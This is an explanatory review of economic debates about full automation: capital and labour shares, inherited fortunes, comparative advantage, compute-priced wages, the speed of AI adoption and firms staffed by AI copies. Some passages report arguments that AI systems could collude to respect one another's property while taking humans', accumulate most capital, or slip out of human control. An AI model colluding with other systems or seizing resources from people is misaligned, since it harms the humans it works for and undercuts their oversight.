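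Albrecht, also an economist, finds this plausible but doubts that the owners' share would reach 100%. It could climb to 60%, 70% or 80% and stay there. For it to reach 100%, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to keep growing forever. Capital would keep growing only if each new machine always earned enough to reward people for saving and to cover its loss of value. Savers might want 3% a year, and AI hardware might plausibly lose 30% of its value each year as better models come out, so a new machine would have to earn more than 33% a year no matter how many machines already existed. Faster progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also raises the return they must earn, because they become obsolete sooner.

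Albrecht's argument weakens the claim that wages would shrink to nothing as a share of income. It is a weaker answer to the concern about inequality, because when owners receive 70% of all income, most income already depends on what people own. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell himself called the effect of full automation on the capital share ambiguous, though he still expected most spending to go to machine-made goods, because new kinds keep appearing. He was more confident that wealth would end up with people who want ever more capital, to explore space or to spread their beliefs. If they keep saving after everyone else has had enough, they will eventually own most of it.

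### Who owns the capital

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| | US Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | above 0.9 |

If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

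Poorer people would probably earn lower returns than richer people, because less of their wealth is in capital that AI producers would use. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Houses make up about half of the total wealth of the poorer half, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares in public companies, compared with 1% for the poorer half.

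The fastest-growing companies may be privately held. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to examine a secretive start-up, while small investors would have to guess its value and so would offer less for its shares. If wealth became very concentrated, companies would have even less reason to go public, since the public would have little money to invest.

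Trammell was less worried about this in the 2026 interview. He estimated that, leaving out tiny companies, private firms account for well under 20% of total company market value. He guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier in the long run, and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. But shares don't necessarily bring much influence. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that companies can issue them without voting rights.

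Trammell and Patel expect gaps between countries to last as well. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and know-how made their underused workers much more productive. If machines don't need workers, an investor has no reason to prefer a country with plenty of workers. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

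### A century of compounding

Small differences in how much people save can matter more than how much they start with. Two families might each own $1 million in shares that earn 8% a year. If one family spends half of that income, its fortune grows by 4% a year. If the other spends a quarter, its fortune grows by 6%.

| After | Growing at 4% | Growing at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $7.1 million | $18.4 million | 2.6 |
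| 100 years | $50.5 million | $339 million | 6.7 |
| 200 years | $2.6 billion | $115 billion | 45 |

After a century, the thriftier family is almost seven times as rich as the other. The same gap would open if both families saved everything, but one earned 6% a year in private companies while the other earned 4% on the stock market. In a fast-growing economy where shares earned 40% a year, families with the same saving habits would see their fortunes grow by 20% and 30% a year, and the gap would open in about 24 years.

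The slower family is still fifty times richer than when it started, so its disempowerment is only relative. A family that starts with no wealth gains nothing at any rate of growth. Today its children can work and save, but in a fully automated economy they would need a gift, an inheritance or help from the state.

Family fortunes such as the Rockefellers' have seldom compounded like this. Patel and Trammell explained why in the interview: heirs squander money, foundations give it away, and before index funds existed, most investors missed the few companies that produced most of the growth. New entrepreneurs also displace old fortunes. They think these checks could weaken. AI advisers would invest well for any heir, trusts could stop heirs from spending the capital, and rich people might live much longer. If AI systems founded the new companies, the new fortunes would go to whoever already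 owned the systems.

The arithmetic is right, but the forecast requires two centuries without a revolution, a confiscation or a change of heart, and few fortunes have gone that long without one of these. Trammell and Patel themselves favour a steep worldwide tax on capital to interrupt the process.

### Would the owners keep their property?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that such inequality would matter much. He argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and someone with all the food, clothing and services they want has little reason to care who owns the robots. He thinks the concern in the essay he is responding to is mostly about envy.

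But plentiful goods don't reach people automatically. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that however far prices fall, a person with no wages and too little capital will starve unless somebody gives them something. A very small tax would keep everyone comfortable in a world that rich. But he says that this support is charity once those people have no leverage. By Pettit's standard they would not be free, however generous it was.

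According to Mowshowitz, Patel answered critics by saying that he objects to the inequality itself, even if everyone else lived on the equivalent of $10 million a year while the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owned galaxies. Mowshowitz would happily accept that outcome. He is more troubled that very rich people can turn their wealth into political power. The essay also discusses this risk, and argues for spreading ownership partly to keep power spread out.

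Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI, and that ideas about property would change if abundance did arrive. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons to a lack of imagination. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the possibility that very well-aligned AI systems would even out people's wealth, but isn't optimistic, because AI companies would first have to tell the systems to follow their own moral judgement.

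Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the essay's premises, but disputes the premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. They assume that people will go on owning most capital, that they will make sensible decisions about it when AI outthinks them, and that everyone will respect their claims indefinitely. He argues that AI systems will find it hard to do business if the law bars them from owning property, but will end up with nearly all of it if the law allows them to, because the best returns will go to the systems that pursue them directly. He adds that AI systems might agree to respect each other's property while taking what belongs to people, just as rich groups that lacked power have often had their property taken.

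The compounding example supports part of this. If an AI system owned the same shares as the two families and spent nothing, its wealth would grow at 8% a year, and after a century it would be six and a half times as rich as the thriftier family. In the interview, Patel similarly expected selection to favour firms and AI systems that keep growing over those that spend. The reasoning that the most patient human savers would end up owning the world applies equally to patient machines, if they could own property. Davidson's argument that human owners would gain control therefore depends heavily on a law that stops AI systems from owning property, and on a state able and willing to enforce it.

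Trammell and Patel have a partial defence, since they set out only to explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy. An economist can reasonably ask who would get rich if property rights survived, without predicting that they will. But Trammell and Patel also advise readers to start accumulating capital as early as possible, which is good advice only if property rights do survive.

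Thompson also objects that wages might never disappear. In 1810, 81% of the US population worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did, because people had found other work that paid far better. He expects people to find new work again, since they will still want some things from other people however good the machines become.

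## The view that people would keep paid work and gain from trade

Thompson's farm workers found other jobs partly because machines still could not do most things. The economic case for continued paid work applies even if machines become better than people at every job. People could still earn money by trading with the firms that owned the machines, because a machine that is cooking cannot do accounts at the same time. Others expect people to keep their jobs for decades because economies adopt new technology slowly.

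### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The English economist David Ricardo made the trade argument about countries in 1817, and economists call the principle comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can cook 6 meals or do 12 sets of accounts in an hour, while a person can cook 2 meals or do 1 set of accounts. The robot is faster at both. But every meal the robot cooks costs two sets of accounts that it could have done instead, and every meal the person cooks costs only half a set. If robots spend a little more time on accounts and people spend a little more time cooking, they produce more in total:

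| Change | Meals | Sets of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One robot-hour moves from cooking to accounts | −6 | +12 |
| Three person-hours move from accounts to cooking | +6 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | +9 |

Nobody has worked longer, and there are nine more sets of accounts to share.

How people fare depends on prices. Suppose robots are so plentiful that some cook while others do accounts, and that hiring one costs $60 an hour. Competition then brings the price of a meal down to $10 and a set of accounts to $5. A cook who makes two meals an hour earns $20, the cost of the robot time needed to make them. She can buy four sets of accounts with that, but could have done only one herself in the same hour.

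If robots become ten times cheaper to hire, the cook's pay drops to $2 an hour. But a meal now costs $1 and a set of accounts 50 cents, so her pay buys the same amount as before. She loses if robots improve only at her own job. If a robot still costs $60 an hour but can cook 12 meals in that time, a meal costs $5 and she earns $10 an hour, which still buys two meals but only two sets of accounts instead of four. She still can't end up worse off than if she cooked for herself, provided that she needs only her own time to do it.

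### Wages set by the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI systems will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless that work also grows indefinitely or becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, science and national defence. All other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy could keep growing without more of it and without its price rising without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality, the courts and possibly academic economics as examples.

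In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy, so machines would have to produce it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle because, as Restrepo points out, Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the robots do in the cooking example.

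Each worker who competes with machines then earns the cost of the compute needed to replace them. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than that, because automating their jobs would be profitable at higher wages, so low wages may be the only reason people still do a job.

Wages can therefore hold steady while the labour share collapses. Let Q be the compute in the economy and H the extra compute that it would take to replace every worker. If machines can be found in every kind of work, output is proportional to Q + H, and the labour share is H / (Q + H). With H fixed at 1:

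| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Workers earn the same in the last row as in the first. The economy has grown 50-fold, and the owners of compute have received all of the growth.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. He also cites an estimate that computing could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the distant future, which would make the labour share indistinguishable from zero. The labour share would fall sooner if AI systems needed less compute than a brain to do the same job.

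The model's optimistic result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things as before. They would earn 1% of what all workers used to earn. If that were more than they could earn outside, the economy would gain from setting up such a zone, so in a competitive economy wages outside must be at least as high. This applies to total wages, so some occupations could still lose a great deal.

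Restrepo's "before", however, is an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because today's economy is already partly automated. A bookkeeper today earns more because software makes her faster but can't do the job without her. Once it can, she loses that advantage, and Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover that loss.

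Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace people in every job. Fans watch athletes because they are human, so a faster machine is no substitute. Restrepo anticipates a version of this objection by asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never got tired and had the skills of the best therapists. His question is reasonable for therapy but has little bearing on sport. Thompson and colleagues add that the economy could keep growing without automating sport, so such jobs could survive in an economy that otherwise looks like Restrepo's, although there would have to be a lot of them to employ most people.

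### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how workers could lose the advantage the bookkeeper has today. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In the paper's model, producing anything takes many tasks, which differ in how much computation a machine would need. Machines can do the tasks that need less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount keeps rising.

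Automation at first raises wages, because plentiful machines take over tasks from scarce workers. But it also crowds workers into the tasks that remain and spreads the machines over more tasks. Investment in new machines makes workers scarce again. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment goes faster.

Workers stay scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, they stay scarce until machines can do ten-elevenths (about 91%) of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, wages climb ever faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe from such a fall.

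Over longer periods people can save and build more machines. Korinek and Suh's formulas and the values they chose for saving, productivity and so on give these growth rates for wages:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 18% | none |

When the automation rate is below 9%, faster automation is good for workers. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth because investment can't keep up. Above 18%, wages fall to a floor and stay there. The 1% row is Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, which roughly matches the past century in rich countries. Automation would have to be about 18 times faster than that to cross the 18% threshold, though different assumptions about saving or productivity would change the threshold.

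The wage floor equals what workers would earn if machines could do nothing, so Restrepo's guarantee holds in this model too, but only just. It is not much comfort, because Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units and the floor is 0.5. Workers whose wages fell to the floor would lose almost two-thirds of their pay.

The table also assumes that people never run out of tasks that machines can't do. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, wages collapse once machines reach it, no matter how much anyone saves. When Korinek and Suh assume full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When they assume five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy, but many harder tasks take much longer. Wages collapse, then begin to recover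 around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. By then, a bookkeeper who lost her job at 55 would have reached retirement age.

Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

### Land, energy and horses

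The cook in the trade example could fall back on cooking for herself only because her meals needed no ingredients. Suppose robots cost $6 an hour and each meal also needs crops from a piece of land. If a meal takes $1 of robot time and $1 of rent on that land, it costs $2. The cook still saves $2 of robot time an hour, so an hour's work buys one meal. If demand for land from data centres and solar farms then raises the rent to $9 per meal, a meal costs $10 and takes her five hours to earn. Cooking for herself wouldn't help, since she would have to pay the same rent for ingredients.

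Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails here, because a zone without AI would compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". A worker who owned land would be rich, but many people own their labour and no land.

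Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. They add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, and keep automation at its traditional slow pace. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, although there are always tasks that only people can do. The shortage of the fixed resource makes it unprofitable to keep building machines, so investment eventually fails to keep up with automation. With the values they use elsewhere, the wage floor falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

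In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors and cars had first made less important and then replaced. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage didn't prevent this decline. A horse could still pull a plough, and its work was worth the tractor time it saved, but once that value fell below the cost of hay, pasture and a stable, farmers stopped breeding horses. Most remaining horses do work such as racing and riding, for which people specifically want a horse.

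The comparison with horses is useful because the theory of trade implies that both sides gain from trading, but not that either side earns enough to live on. Unlike horses, though, people can retrain, buy shares and vote to tax the machines that replace them. If human wages fell below the cost of food, whether people could eat would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them.

### Living on property instead of wages

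Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made the case for trade in January 2025 while commenting on a forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues. He compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence as industry grew. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people became better off. He argued that AI systems with their own aims could likewise grow more powerful than people and still benefit them through peaceful trade. He added that such systems may matter morally, in which case their gains would count too.

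Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to sell if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as pensioners do today. He didn't appeal to comparative advantage. He had made a related point in 2024, when he criticized *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* for defining disempowerment too vaguely to distinguish real harm from a future in which people received less than 1% of the world's income but lived very well.

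So although Barnett talks about trade, he is defending a future in which people live on income from property. That makes his view closer to Davidson's than to Restrepo's, and it leaves out anyone who owns nothing. Turner also asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns than people and eventually own all the capital. The calculations about patient investors support this worry if the law lets AI systems own property.

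Barnett expects the law to protect people. He pointed out that any individual is helpless against the rest of society, yet few people fear that everyone else will rob them. Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the people who could rob an individual are individuals themselves and want the same protection. Mowshowitz warns that AI systems might extend that protection only to each other. The history of aristocrats is mixed, since most British ones stayed comfortable as their influence declined but Russian ones lost their estates after 1917.

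### How quickly AI would spread

Even if wages eventually collapse, it matters a great deal whether this takes five years or fifty. Restrepo describes two extreme cases. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only when they can spare the compute for it, so wages change gradually and workers have time to move. If compute is plentiful and the hard part is working out how to automate each job, firms adopt each solution as soon as it is found. Workers whose jobs are still safe can earn very high wages, then suddenly lose much of their pay when a program can do the last thing only they could do.

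The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a separate, superintelligent species. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion, 2026), Narayanan explains that many things have to go right before a business can get something useful out of a more capable AI system. He expects this to take decades.

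In growth models with weak links, the slowest step limits the whole process, so even impressive machines can have modest effects. Suppose a house takes ten weeks to build, four of them spent on design, permits and ordering materials. An AI system that did those jobs instantly would cut the time to six weeks, and a system a thousand times better could not shorten it further. Demand for builders would rise because everything else that goes into a house would be cheaper. Korinek and Suh's model works similarly, which is why automation raises wages in it for so long.

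American data are consistent with a slow start. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. These figures measure extra spending and exclude any productivity gains. Furman calls the signs that AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large".

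A few months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, similarly found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on productivity and the labour market appeared small. The Indian Express reports in *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". The article also reports a survey in which 80% of firms saw no effect on their productivity or employment.

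*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) gives a more hopeful reading of the productivity figures, in which productivity follows a J-curve, lagging while firms reorganise around a new technology and then taking off, and the take-off began in 2025. Output per hour did grow by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment grew by only 0.07% over the same period.

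None of this shows how long the rest will take. According to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, technologies of this kind usually become better and cheaper first, then firms adopt them, and only then does productivity rise measurably. Small effects in 2026 are what we would expect near the start of that sequence, whether the change was going to be fast or slow.

People who predicted slow progress in AI itself have a poor record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when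 AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The forecasters sometimes did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts it checked were fairly close, though one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

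Todd's evidence is also more about what AI can do than about what it has changed. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Revenue is a partial exception, because it shows that customers are paying for AI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. That is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

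Narayanan and Kapoor could have underestimated AI and still be right about the economy. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to their essay, argues that they understate AI's impact, though it accepts that success on tests doesn't always mean usefulness and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the view that people would keep paid work holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

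### Physical work as the last bottleneck

Firms also have a reason to automate weak links. The more valuable a builder's time becomes, the more a company can earn from a robot that does the same work. Whether people keep a large share of income in the long run may depend on whether some essential work can never be automated.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers physical work for this role. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people do without thinking, such as walking or picking up a cup, are harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as mathematics. Bara builds this into Restrepo's model. In his example, mental and physical work each account for half of output, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work.

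If compute grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all mental work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls from 100% to 50%. It stays there for about 80 years, until there is enough compute to automate physical work too, and then falls to zero. The labour share stays above zero permanently only if some essential physical work can never be automated, or if compute stops growing.

The dates depend heavily on the inputs. If compute doubled every year, physical work would last only until about year 27. But Bara's economy has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion would take another 44 years at his growth rate. Narayanan might have welcomed the argument, but he rejects its premise, Moravec's paradox, which he calls "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*.

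Thompson and colleagues give a better reason to expect a long transition. Machines may be able to do a job long before they can do it cheaply. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform. It found that employing people for many of these tasks would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that improvements in ordinary processors slowed from about 52% a year around 2000 to 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. But better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. By their figures, algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute.

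Most of the reasons to expect AI to spread slowly concern existing firms, which have to change their procedures, retrain their staff and decide what they trust a machine to do. A firm run by AI systems from the start would have no old procedures to change. In the bookkeeping country, bookkeepers at the human firms lost their jobs because the clients left, which did not require those firms to adopt AI.

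## Whether firms without people can outcompete firms with them

The typical human firm in the bookkeeping country employed ten bookkeepers. One firm could have employed all 2,500, and its owner would have had good reason to want a monopoly. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why this rarely happens. Firms exist because using a market has costs, since somebody has to find a supplier, agree a price and enforce the contract. An employer avoids much of this by telling staff what to do. But managing staff also has costs, which rise as the firm grows, until buying the next service is cheaper than producing it in-house.

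Many of those costs come from human limits. An employee can keep track of only so many colleagues. A good bookkeeper knows things about a client that she never writes down, so a colleague who takes over starts out knowing less. People also have their own careers to think about, and in a large firm it is harder to notice who is putting in little effort.

If AI systems lack these limits, a firm without people might grow far larger than a human firm. It might then outcompete the human firm on cost even if its AI systems were worse at the work than the human firm's staff.

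### Why AI copies might work together better

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. One copy can pass another its complete working state, including every document and half-finished calculation. Developers can in principle give all the copies the same goal, so nobody needs to watch for shirking. Adding a copy costs only the compute to run it.

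In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers, while a central version learns from everything the copies see. A company could also duplicate a whole team that had worked well. Human companies can't copy their people, which may be why the best-run ones haven't taken over every industry. Patel was only 25% sure that his picture was roughly right. He also notes that owners would be at a disadvantage, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

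Copies of an AI system also share its mistakes. Suppose ten bookkeepers each have a 10% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If their errors are independent, on average one of them gets it wrong. Ten identical copies might each have the same 10% chance, but if one misread the rule, all ten would. Hadfield and Koh worry that errors like these would not average out across an economy where many firms used the same system.

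An owner might keep people to catch such errors, but this helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI system gets 4 of every 100 accounts wrong. A human reviewer corrects half of those but introduces errors into 3% of the accounts that were right. The firm now sends out about five wrong accounts instead of four, and also pays the reviewer's salary. Hadfield and Koh expect people to make the final decisions for now, but don't think this is inevitable.

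### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat competence and coordination as separate abilities. Competence is how well a team does its tasks, and coordination is how well its members keep up their output as the team grows. Imas, Koh and Legg all work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives their own views.

In their main example, firms make a product that needs both coding and writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills at the two tasks, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. Someone with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone. The output of each worker is then:

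Output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

L is the team's competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly as a small firm grows and then levels off. Its strength, φ, is 7/4. The third factor is the gain from workers building on each other's work, and the last is the loss from spreading their attention over more colleagues.

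If coordination is below 1, the cost of divided attention eventually wins. Output per worker peaks at a best firm size, m*:

m* = φ / (1 − y) − 1

A team with coordination of 0.75 therefore does best with six members. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so more skilled workers produce more at every size but have no reason to form larger firms. Better coordination does make larger firms worthwhile, and as it approaches 1 the best size grows very fast:

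| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker if competence is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 21.6 |

The best firm size at 0.99 is 29 times the best size at 0.75, but output per worker only about doubles. In this model, firm size responds much more to coordination than productivity does.

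### An economy of fourteen workers

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. Both groups have a coordination of 0.75. The coordinators have a skill of only 1 at each task but a coordination of 0.97.

Six coders working together make 5.0 units each. If three writers replace three of the coders, the team's average skill is 5 at both coding and writing, so its competence rises from 1.8 to 5. Each member then makes about 13.8 units, though no one has become more skilled. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, and it explains how a human firm can beat an AI system that outperforms each of its employees.

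The twelve specialists would make slightly less per person in one firm than in two firms of six. Adding the two coordinators to form two firms of seven raises total output from 165 units to 182. A coordinator earns 2.41 in a team but would earn 0.70 working alone.

AI copies then enter, each costing 1 to run. Any person can leave for an outside option worth 0.25, which represents what they would gain by doing something else. Firms can sell in a deep market, where demand is practically unlimited, or in a niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units. Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI. "Minimal AGI" matches the average person working alone. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at both tasks, while "supercooperative" AI has coordination above 1 but doesn't beat the best people at every task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above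 1.

| | AI skill at each task | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 1 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

When AI is supercompetent but coordinates no better than the average person, human coordinators earn more than specialists because they make a team of very skilled AI copies more productive. If AI also coordinates well, human coordinators are the first to lose their jobs. Today's advice to learn to manage AI agents would therefore be good only in the first case.

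All twelve specialists keep their jobs in every row, but their wage falls by about 94% from the first row to the last. The price of their product falls about as far, as it did for the cook when robots became cheaper to hire, so their standard of living depends on the price of everything else. The last row describes AI that has only just reached superintelligence, and Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to jobs if it keeps improving.

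### Sudden and gradual displacement

Imas and colleagues show how jobs disappear by raising the outside option to 1, equal to the cost of an AI copy. A human team then closes unless it produces at least as much per member as an AI team does per copy.

In one scenario, AI has a skill of 4 at each task, and its coordination slowly improves from 0.80. The human teams have a skill of 5 and make 13.8 units per person. The AI copies make 12.2 units each at first and catch up when their coordination reaches about 0.852. They are still less skilled than the human teams, but they now work in firms of about eleven instead of six. The human-only firms then close, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero.

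Until then, all twelve specialists have jobs, and their wage falls only from 1.14 to 1. Observers would get no warning from employment figures, or from most tests of AI, which measure how well one system does a task by itself. Imas and colleagues point out that the final improvement could be too small to show up on any benchmark, while an industry far from its threshold could see dramatic progress in AI and reorganise very little.

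In the other scenario, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill at each task rises from 3. At the start, people and AI copies already work in the same firm, which has eleven members, including 4.6 human specialists (the model allows fractions). The firm employs 2.4 specialists when AI skill reaches 3.15 and none when it is near 3.30. This gradual decline could still be fast, because it takes only a 10% improvement in AI skill.

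The gradual and sudden cases differ in whether firms gain from mixing people and AI. In the gradual case, the first few human specialists make up for the AI copies' weaker task skills, and each further specialist adds less. As AI improves, the firm needs fewer specialists. In the sudden case, adding people to an AI team would make it less coordinated, and this does more harm in larger teams. People and AI therefore work in separate firms, and customers choose between all-human and all-AI firms.

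This threshold depends heavily on what people could earn elsewhere. If the outside option were still 0.25, the human teams could survive by accepting lower pay until each AI copy made about 55 units. Copies with a skill of 4 make at most about 23 units when their coordination is 1 or less, so the specialists would keep their jobs, but their wage would fall to about 0.60. The sharp drop also depends on all twelve specialists having the same outside option. A specialist willing to work for 0.80 would keep their job until AI coordination reached about 0.93.

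The specialists in this example lose nothing when they leave, because they earn 1 whether they stay or leave. This is implausible for a real industry, because if 2,500 bookkeepers all looked for other work in the same year, they would push down the pay for it. The model also doesn't specify how long the change takes. "Sudden" means that a small improvement in AI changes the outcome, but customers could still take years to switch, and in the bookkeeping country they took eight.

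### Firms with no best size

When coordination is below 1, an industry grows by adding more firms of roughly the best size, so each firm's share of a very large market is tiny. When coordination is above 1, each worker becomes more productive as the firm grows, without limit. Any firm can then lower its costs by absorbing its rivals, and in a very large market one giant AI firm ends up with nearly all production. In a small market, a giant firm would run out of customers before its advantage had built up, so human teams can survive, as the specialists do in the last two rows of the wage table.

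If the advantage from coordination were only slightly above 1, it would build up slowly as a firm grew. At 1.05, a firm with a million copies produces about 41% more per copy than a firm with a thousand. A government could offset this large cost advantage with a tax, and customers might pay that much to avoid depending on a single supplier. At 1.60, the same difference in size would make each copy about 63 times as productive.

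Imas and colleagues think regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over like this. They describe their results as consequences of the model's assumptions rather than forecasts, and call the output formula a little "ad hoc".

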